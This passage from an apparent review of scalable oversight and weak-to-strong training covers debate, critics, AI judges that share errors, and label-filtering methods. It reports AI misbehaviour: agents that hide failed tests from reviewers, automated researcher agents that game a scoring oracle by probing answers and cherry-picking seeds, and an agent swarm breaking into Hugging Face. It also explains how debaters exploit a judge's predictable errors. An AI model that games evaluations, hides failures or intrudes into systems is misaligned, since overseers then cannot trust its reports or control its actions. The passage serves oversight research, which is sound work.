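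Some of this came from the opposite error, where a participant who knew little about the subject believed a confident false claim from the assistant. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that teams did worse if people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves. So a supervisor who asks the assistant first may adopt its mistake, but stating an opinion first may lead the assistant to simply agree. Writing down a private answer and then asking a neutral question would avoid both problems. Some QuALITY participants took to building a claim into the question ("Tell me why Maitland was not at the party"), which is safe only if the claim is true.

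### Debate and consultancy

Another way to stop a model from siding with the supervisor is to assign it an answer to argue for. In *consultancy*, one model argues for its assigned answer, which may be wrong, and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before the same judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debates between AI systems, traces the idea to Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei's paper *AI Safety via Debate*.

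Consultancy shows what happens when a judge hears only one case. Suppose the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge believes 80% of what they hear, whichever side it supports. The judge is then right in 80% of the cases where the consultant is right and 20% of the others, which averages 50%, the same as guessing. In a debate, the judge's credulity helps both sides equally, so the decision depends on which case is stronger. An assistant that echoes its supervisor is worse than an ordinary consultant, because it argues for the wrong answer exactly when the supervisor already believes it.

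Experiments with people support the comparison. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a study in which judges chose between two answers about a story they couldn't read. The debaters had competitive experience and included half of New York University's debate team. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. For error copying, the better match may matter as much as the higher accuracy, since a developer can give less weight to a doubtful label but can't identify a confident mistake. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

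As the talk mentions, its human experiment covered only one domain, which is an important limit. Also, because the story is hidden from the judge, the debaters' advantage is that they know facts the judge doesn't, and a quotation can settle a dispute. But a supervisor of a more capable model might have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* looks at code and logic, where reasoning matters more. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttal rounds left the judge's labels about as good as before, as measured by macro-F1, a score that weights each kind of verdict equally. According to the post, rebuttals may still be useful when training debaters.

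It also recommends two checks before using debate to produce rewards. The first is whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second is whether the judge uses the critic's objections as prompts to check the work instead of taking them on trust. If the judge simply believes the critic, the critic's errors replace the judge's, and the student can learn those just as easily, perhaps more easily if the student and critic are similar models.

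### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

Debate assumes that true arguments are, on the whole, more persuasive to the judge. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* states that honesty is the debaters' best strategy under some reasonable assumptions. If the judge tends to believe arguments in general, the effect cancels out because it helps both debaters equally. But if the judge holds a false belief about the subject, the debater whose position fits that belief has an advantage every time the subject comes up.

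According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), debate would give developers of very capable systems a training signal that rewards what they actually want if three other conditions held. Developers would need guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviours, a solution to *obfuscated arguments* (long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate, even if the other debater suspects there is one), and good human input. Debate therefore still depends on accurate human judgement, though it tries to make a limited amount of it go further.

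The follow-up post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the requirement more precisely. It describes a debate as a tree in which the debaters split a hard question into smaller ones, split those again, and ask a person only the questions at the ends of the branches. The whole procedure has to give safe results even though some of the human answers are wrong.

The average error rate is a poor measure of the danger, because the debaters influence which questions the person gets. Suppose a person would answer 98 of 100 possible end questions correctly. They would be wrong 2% of the time if the question were chosen at random, but a dishonest debater who can predict the two mistakes will steer the argument towards those questions whenever it can. The honest debater has to anticipate this and find a line of argument that avoids both. The post offers ways to strengthen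 the procedure as a partial mitigation. These work only if the errors are few enough, and the honest debater knows enough about them, to find such a line of argument.

A debater trained to persuade a human judge benefits from learning the judge's predictable mistakes, as does a student trained on the judge's labels. But in a debate, the opponent has a reason to stop the debater from exploiting those mistakes.

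Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both the original proposal and these posts, doesn't think experiments have tested the difficult parts of the proposal. He thinks later studies of debate and other scalable oversight methods have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to expose the problem. The comparisons with consultancy can't fill this gap, because a judge who checks quotations from a short story seldom faces an argument too long to check.

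In August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference. 80,000 Hours describes Irving as the cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In the transcript by gustaf (2026), the two start by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, while the listener raises a hand to show how strongly he disagrees. Yudkowsky first claimed that current human institutions, or any much like them, cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later returned to scalable oversight and discussed it in depth.

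Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make regular mistakes that a system can predict. In his work on debate, Irving accepts that systematic error is a weak point and asks how many such errors a well-designed procedure can tolerate. So they needn't disagree about whether people err predictably. If human mistakes are common and easy to find, an honest debater will often be unable to avoid them, and Yudkowsky's pessimism looks right. If they are confined to a few subjects, a debate can probably avoid most of them. Nobody has counted these mistakes on the questions that matter most, where people need help to judge a more capable system.

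### Critics that give no verdict

In debate, the supervisor still has to choose an answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model instead comments on a larger model's answer, and the larger model revises it. The critic can point out that a condition is missing or that the reasoning looks incomplete, without solving the problem or saying which answer is right. A supervisor that would mislabel an item may still be able to give useful advice about it.

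They first tried this without any training. In the main test, a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model criticised a 14-billion-parameter one on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The researchers also gave the larger model critiques selected in hindsight. Where such critiques existed, the "best" had turned a wrong answer into a right one in another attempt at the same problem, and the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

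| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| The weak critic's own comment on each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best critique, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Worst critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

Misleading critiques lowered scores on the science questions. With four attempts, the worst critiques reduced the score from 74.8% without any critique to 68.2%.

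The gains are harder to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so even useless advice can raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right if it makes the model change its answer more often. With a single attempt, the critic's help raised GPQA accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 50.5% to 52.0%. In a separate test on 60 competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model solved two more problems with criticism from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The gain on IFEval was larger, at 10.5 points. But over 16 attempts, even the worst critiques produced about 10 of the 13 points gained, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having a second try. A control in which the larger model revised its answer without any critique would show how much.

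Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training. In each round, the larger model answers a question several times, the critic comments, and the larger model revises. A filter keeps the useful critiques. The larger model then acts as a teacher when it is shown the critique and as a student when it is not. The student learns to match the teacher's next-word probabilities at every step of the student's own answer, so it should behave as if it had seen the critique. Jin and colleagues report that the model improved from round to round on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

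A critique leaves more of the decision to the better-informed model than a label does, which helps against error copying. But the filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the advice is relevant. Checking correctness requires an answer key, and with that key the filter can reject advice that would have passed on the critic's misconceptions.

Without the answer key, someone has to decide which revisions are improvements. If the weak supervisor decides, critiques that push answers towards its own mistaken beliefs will pass the filter, and the student will learn from them. A weak critic's advice could also be systematically wrong. For example, a critic that mistakes length for thoroughness will keep asking for more detail, and a student can learn to supply it without being told that any particular answer was wrong.

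### Several AI supervisors with the same blind spot

A developer with one unreliable supervisor may want to use five and take a vote, which is cheap if the supervisors are AI systems. This works well when the supervisors' errors are independent, because the vote averages most of them out.

Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 items contain a trap that fools all five judges, and that each judge independently gets one in eight of the other 800 wrong. Each judge is then wrong on 300 items. If all their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 163 items. Because they share the 200 trap items, the majority is wrong on about 213, and adding more judges like these cannot bring that below 200.

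A unanimous verdict is even more misleading. If the errors were independent, five judges who agreed would be right 98.6% of the time. With the shared trap, they agree on the right answer for about 410 items and on the wrong answer for about 200, so unanimous labels are right only 67% of the time. The shared errors are also the worst ones to put in a training set, because they follow a pattern and all five judges agree on them.

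AI systems are likely to share some mistakes, since they have much of their training in common and Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate models make similar mistakes. A panel of models from several developers should do better than five copies of one model, but the developers may have trained on much of the same text. Adding people helps if their misconceptions differ from the models', but it helps less if they consult the same assistant before voting.

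There is a hint of that last problem in Bowman and colleagues' results. On MMLU, combining four people's answers raised accuracy by 8.8 points when they worked alone but only 2.6 when they all used the assistant. One explanation is that the assistant had given several people the same false information. On QuALITY, combining answers added only 1.4 points when people worked alone but 9.2 when they used the assistant. Participants could check the assistant's claims against the story, and people who checked different passages would have made different mistakes. But with 100 questions in each condition, chance could account for part of either difference.

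Developers already depend on AI help for oversight that people can't do alone. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR gave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and reported that these agents were often unreliable.

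METR had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its usage limits, so at least some of the reviewing models apparently came from the company whose agents were under investigation. Their findings may still be correct, but if the reviewers and the agents shared a blind spot, adding more reviewers of the same kind would have increased agreement without making the findings more reliable. To estimate how often that happens, investigators could have people read a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the AI reviewers' conclusions, and then compare the two sets of conclusions.

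## Which training methods reduce error copying?

Even with an assistant, a supervisor will mislabel some items, and the developer usually won't know which. The training method can still limit the damage by letting the student overrule labels, passing labels up through models of intermediate size, discarding or rewriting doubtful labels, or avoiding labels on hard items. Researchers have reported large gains from several of these methods, but nearly all in experiments on the ordinary mistakes of small language models. Students have trouble predicting those mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on mistakes that a student can predict easily.

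### Letting the student overrule a label

The best-known remedy is the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues added to their weak-to-strong experiments. The student trains partly on the supervisor's verdict and partly on its own:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *w*) + α × CE(*f*, *s*)

Here *f* is the student's probability for "correct", *w* is the supervisor's probability, and *s* is the student's current verdict, rounded to 1 or 0. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for comparing the prediction *f* with a target, here *w* or *s*. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on the blended target (1 − α)*w* + α*s*.

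Suppose a long answer is correct, but the supervisor gives it only a 20% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student's estimate down towards 20%. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student becomes slightly less confident but still classifies the answer as correct.

Burns and colleagues raised α, the weight on the student's own verdict, from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once α exceeds 0.5, which happens about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the blended target always falls on the student's side of 50%, however sure the supervisor is. After that, the supervisor's label for an item can weaken the student's verdict on that item but can't reverse it, although training on other items still can.

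The confidence loss also protects the student's own mistakes from correction. Suppose the supervisor gives a correct answer an 80% chance of being right, but the student gives it 40%. The loss rounds the student's 40% down to 0, so the blended target is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Ordinary training would raise the student's estimate toward 80%, but the confidence loss lowers it toward 20%, making the student more confident in the wrong answer.

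This trade is worthwhile if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. If a large student is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, using its answers instead of the supervisor's avoids 40 errors. If a smaller student is right in only 45, using its answers adds 10. The results fit this. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also made little difference or hurt performance on datasets where larger models were less accurate than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels.

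Much of the gain came from students copying fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which was also the main reason they agreed with their supervisors less often. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so error agreement was under 50%. For the widest gaps, stopping training at the ideal moment also mattered less, adding about 5 points of PGR instead of 15.

In the rounding step, Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "correct", which suited their balanced datasets. Setting it this way usually made little difference, but in a few settings the difference was significant. A developer can't use this method without knowing what share of the answers is correct, and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

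Unlike most remedies, the confidence loss has been tested on errors that are easy to predict. Burns and colleagues concluded from their altered labels that it can help even when errors are easy to imitate, but it helped very little on average when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer. One likely reason is that the loss gives the student's own answers little weight at the start of training. If the student learns to copy the supervisor during that period, the extra term then reinforces the copied answers. The same could happen if pretraining had already made the student likely to answer with "what people would say".

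They also tried more general ways to stop a student from fitting its labels too closely, such as stronger penalties on large weights, updating only a small part of the model, and averaging the weights over training. None gave a clear improvement. They note that their students were bad at imitating the supervisor anyway, so these methods might matter more where imitation is easy.

### Taking smaller steps

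A student may learn better from a supervisor that is only slightly weaker than itself. In *bootstrapping*, a small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still. Burns and colleagues put two models between the supervisor and the student, and used 50,000 new chess puzzles for each step. PGR rose, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept improving with student size instead of levelling off.

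Bootstrapping helped only slightly in preliminary tests on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. That makes sense, because chess was the only one of the three on which larger students had recovered less of the gap. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also tested plain bootstrapping on chess puzzles, with a series of Qwen3 models. The final 14-billion-parameter student solved 39.1% of them, compared with 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

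Small steps can't remove an error that every model in the series learns easily. Suppose a supervisor makes 300 errors, and each new student repeats 60% of its teacher's errors and adds none of its own. After three steps, about 65 errors remain. But if 150 of the 300 follow a rule as simple as the one about long items, and every student learns that rule perfectly, about 182 remain. Neither study tested this, because both began with the ordinary mistakes of a small model.

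### Discarding suspect labels

The simplest filter keeps only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5–20% in each class and found that this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70–80%. This filter also keeps any misconception the supervisor holds confidently.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter the supervisor's labels with a *trust function*, a small neural network that takes as input the supervisor model's internal activations at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They train it on questions with known answers, then use it to score the supervisor's labels on other datasets in the same format. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. In one case, they trained a trust function on MMLU, a collection of exam questions,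 and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets.

The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples. The last two columns differ in the choice of examples as well as the labels.

| Supervisor and student | Task | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | General knowledge | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
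| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | General knowledge | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | Competition mathematics | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | Chess puzzles | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | Chess puzzles | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The first row also shows that PGR can make a method look more effective than it is. The OLMo2 supervisor was right 43.1% of the time, so the student would have a PGR of 0.81 without any training, and random weak labels raise this only to 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore use the untrained student's accuracy as the baseline instead of the supervisor's. By that measure, random weak labels recover 12% of the possible improvement and trusted ones recover 96%.

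In the last row, trusted weak labels did better than correct ones. The trust function's preference for easier puzzles doesn't explain this, because when the researchers picked random labels with the same mix of difficulty, smaller students gained but the two largest, including this one, did not. Some of the supervisor's "errors" were in fact good moves, which explains a little of the result. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced every move that differed from the answer key, about 5% of the labels, the student's score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%.

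A trust function must be trained on correct labels. If the people who labelled its training questions shared the supervisor's misconception, it would learn to treat that misconception as correct. It also works much less well on a new task format, such as chess after training on multiple-choice questions. Finally, it needs the supervisor's activations as input, which a developer can't get from a human. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels to future work.

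The method was not tested on errors designed to be easy to predict, and we can't tell from the accuracy of the selected labels how it would do on them. About 95% of the trusted chess labels were right, but a student could still learn the remaining mistakes if they were all of one kind.

Their procedure for choosing how many labels to keep has the same shortcoming, because it limits how many errors get through but not whether they follow a pattern. With a few correct labels from the target task, a developer can measure the error rate among the *n* labels above a cut-off, then add a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*). If the cut-off was fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds this total with a probability of at most δ. For example, if 4% of 500 labels above the cut-off are wrong and δ is 5%, the upper bound is about 9.5%.

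### Rewriting suspect labels

A wrong label can still show what kind of answer the supervisor wanted. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a small model that teaches a larger one to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model said, in a pirate's voice, that it was John Wayne. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 some of the small model's other answers and asked it the same question. GPT-3.5 also answered like a pirate, but correctly named Paul Newman. The researchers then fine-tuned the larger model on answers rewritten in this way.

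The comparison used GPT-4o-mini as the student, and GPT-4o graded the content and style of the student's answers out of 10. The table gives the scores on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor.

| Training method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Supervisor's answers mixed with the student's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

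The last row shows a substitute for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't apply to OpenAI's closed models. They instead gave the student each question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the student's own. This protected the facts but lost most of the style. Bootstrapping lost many of the facts but kept the style.

Somerstep and colleagues also argue that weak supervision succeeds only if the student ends up better than it was before training. Training GPT-3.5 on weak labels often made it less accurate on mathematics problems, whereas training it on rewritten labels made it more accurate. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the rewritten labels.

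Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of possible ways of answering, which they call concepts. The weak examples show the model which concept to use, and the chance of picking the wrong one shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the proof assumes that the supervisor's errors aren't evidence for any other concept in the mixture. This excludes the concept "answer as this supervisor would", which would fit the supervisor's examples best and reproduce the same mistakes in the rewritten labels. The experiments don't test this case either, because a strong model that knows the right answer has no particular reason to predict a smaller model's specific mistake, such as saying that John Wayne played Billy the Kid.

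A developer could also interpret evaluators' feedback using a model of what they believe about the AI system's behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes this approach. Suppose an agent hides a failed test, and a reviewer who thinks every test passed rates its work 8 out of 10. Ordinary training rewards the agent for hiding the failure. A developer who models the reviewer's belief would treat the 8 as a rating of work that passes its tests. If the reviewer gives a 2 to work with similar failures they can see, the agent should also get a 2 for the work with the hidden failure.

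With this approach, a student's ability to predict human mistakes is useful because the developer needs those predictions to correct the ratings. But a wrong model of the reviewer's beliefs can make the ratings more misleading. If the developer assumes that the reviewer noticed the failed test, the rating of 8 will seem to be evidence that reviewers don't mind hidden failures.

### Doing without labels on hard items

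In *easy-to-hard training*, the student sees only items that its supervisors can label correctly, and the developer hopes that it will judge harder ones by the same standard. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty based on human players' results. They trained models only on easy puzzles, with rating cutoffs from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, but on puzzles above 2,000 they did no better than without the training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy items often did well, though training on harder items generally helped.

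This training gives the student no supervisor errors to copy, but it doesn't discourage the student from predicting what people would say. As in the vault example, correct labels alone can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no correct labels. It searches for answers that fit together, on the assumption that a model's true beliefs are more consistent than its false ones. One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), adds "Yes" and then "No" to the same question, records the model's activations each time, and trains a probe to give the two versions opposite and confident scores. Another, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other, each of which the model can predict from the others. Fine-tuning on such labels has matched fine-tuning on correct ones for small training sets.

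But a particular person's beliefs can also be consistent, and so can labels based on political leaning or tone. If one of these stands out more clearly than truth in the model's activations, the search may find it first.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

In February 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this concern by comparing unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on datasets designed to cause errors. Most of the tests used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained as an assistant. The methods either prompted the model or applied a linear probe to its activations.

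The first dataset contained many school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it a conspicuous feature. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. This is probably because somebody's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

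No supervisor had trained the model to agree with the character, and the unsupervised methods used no human labels. These methods can still pick out a person's opinion instead of the truth, so the risk of following the supervisor's beliefs remains even without the supervisor's labels.

Similar problems occurred with real features. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for both accuracy and political stance, which were unrelated in this test. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one that combined many probes gave answers that matched the statement's political stance better than its accuracy. In a dataset of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, although the prompt asked only about explicitness.

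The study also tested datasets in which almost every item has the same answer, as would be normal for a developer looking for rare bad behaviour. One task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method achieved an AUC above 0.75. It used training data labelled with which of two numbers was larger, so the imbalance didn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

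Finally, the researchers mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and reserve very high or low scores for the mathematics. The researchers measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that the method was no more decisive about mathematics than about politics. Every method stayed below 60%, even though some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

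The researchers also tried combining several probes, or training one probe on both easy labels and consistency. Both approaches helped in some tests, but not reliably. The study concludes that earlier, cleaner tests probably made these methods look better than they are. It didn't cover methods that fine-tune the student, such as the confidence loss, but that loss also reinforces answers the model is already confident in, so it could have the same weakness.

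### Automated researchers

If AI systems can search for better training methods, they can try far more ideas than people can. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the weak-to-strong problem. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared the results.

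Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques for its supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

Most of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail combine ideas covered above. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS to find a direction in the student's activations that seemed to represent the truth, then gave more weight to training examples where this direction agreed with the weak label. It then adjusted the student so that its answers were confident and didn't depend on which reply came first.

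Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each kind of item. Suppose the strong model assigns a 70% probability to people preferring reply A, but the supervisor chooses B. On similar items, the supervisor chooses B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 54%. The student trains on this probability instead of the supervisor's label. The method had no correct labels, so it estimated the supervisor's error rates from the strong model's predictions.

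The score of 0.97 is probably too high. The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test items, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to suit the test set. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept the best. An agent could also learn the right answer to an item by changing one prediction, resubmitting it and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, some agents ran the programs instead of learning to judge them. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected such entries and disqualified them.

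Performance on other tasks is a better guide. Wen and colleagues applied the two best methods from the chat data to mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human result there. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where it relied on untrained predictions that were much less accurate.

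The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, because its preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

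Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as sycophancy. The weak-to-strong experiments used only labels with the ordinary mistakes of a small model. Their code and data are public, so other researchers could replace those labels with ones that are wrong on the longest items, as Burns and colleagues did, and test which of the agents' methods still work.
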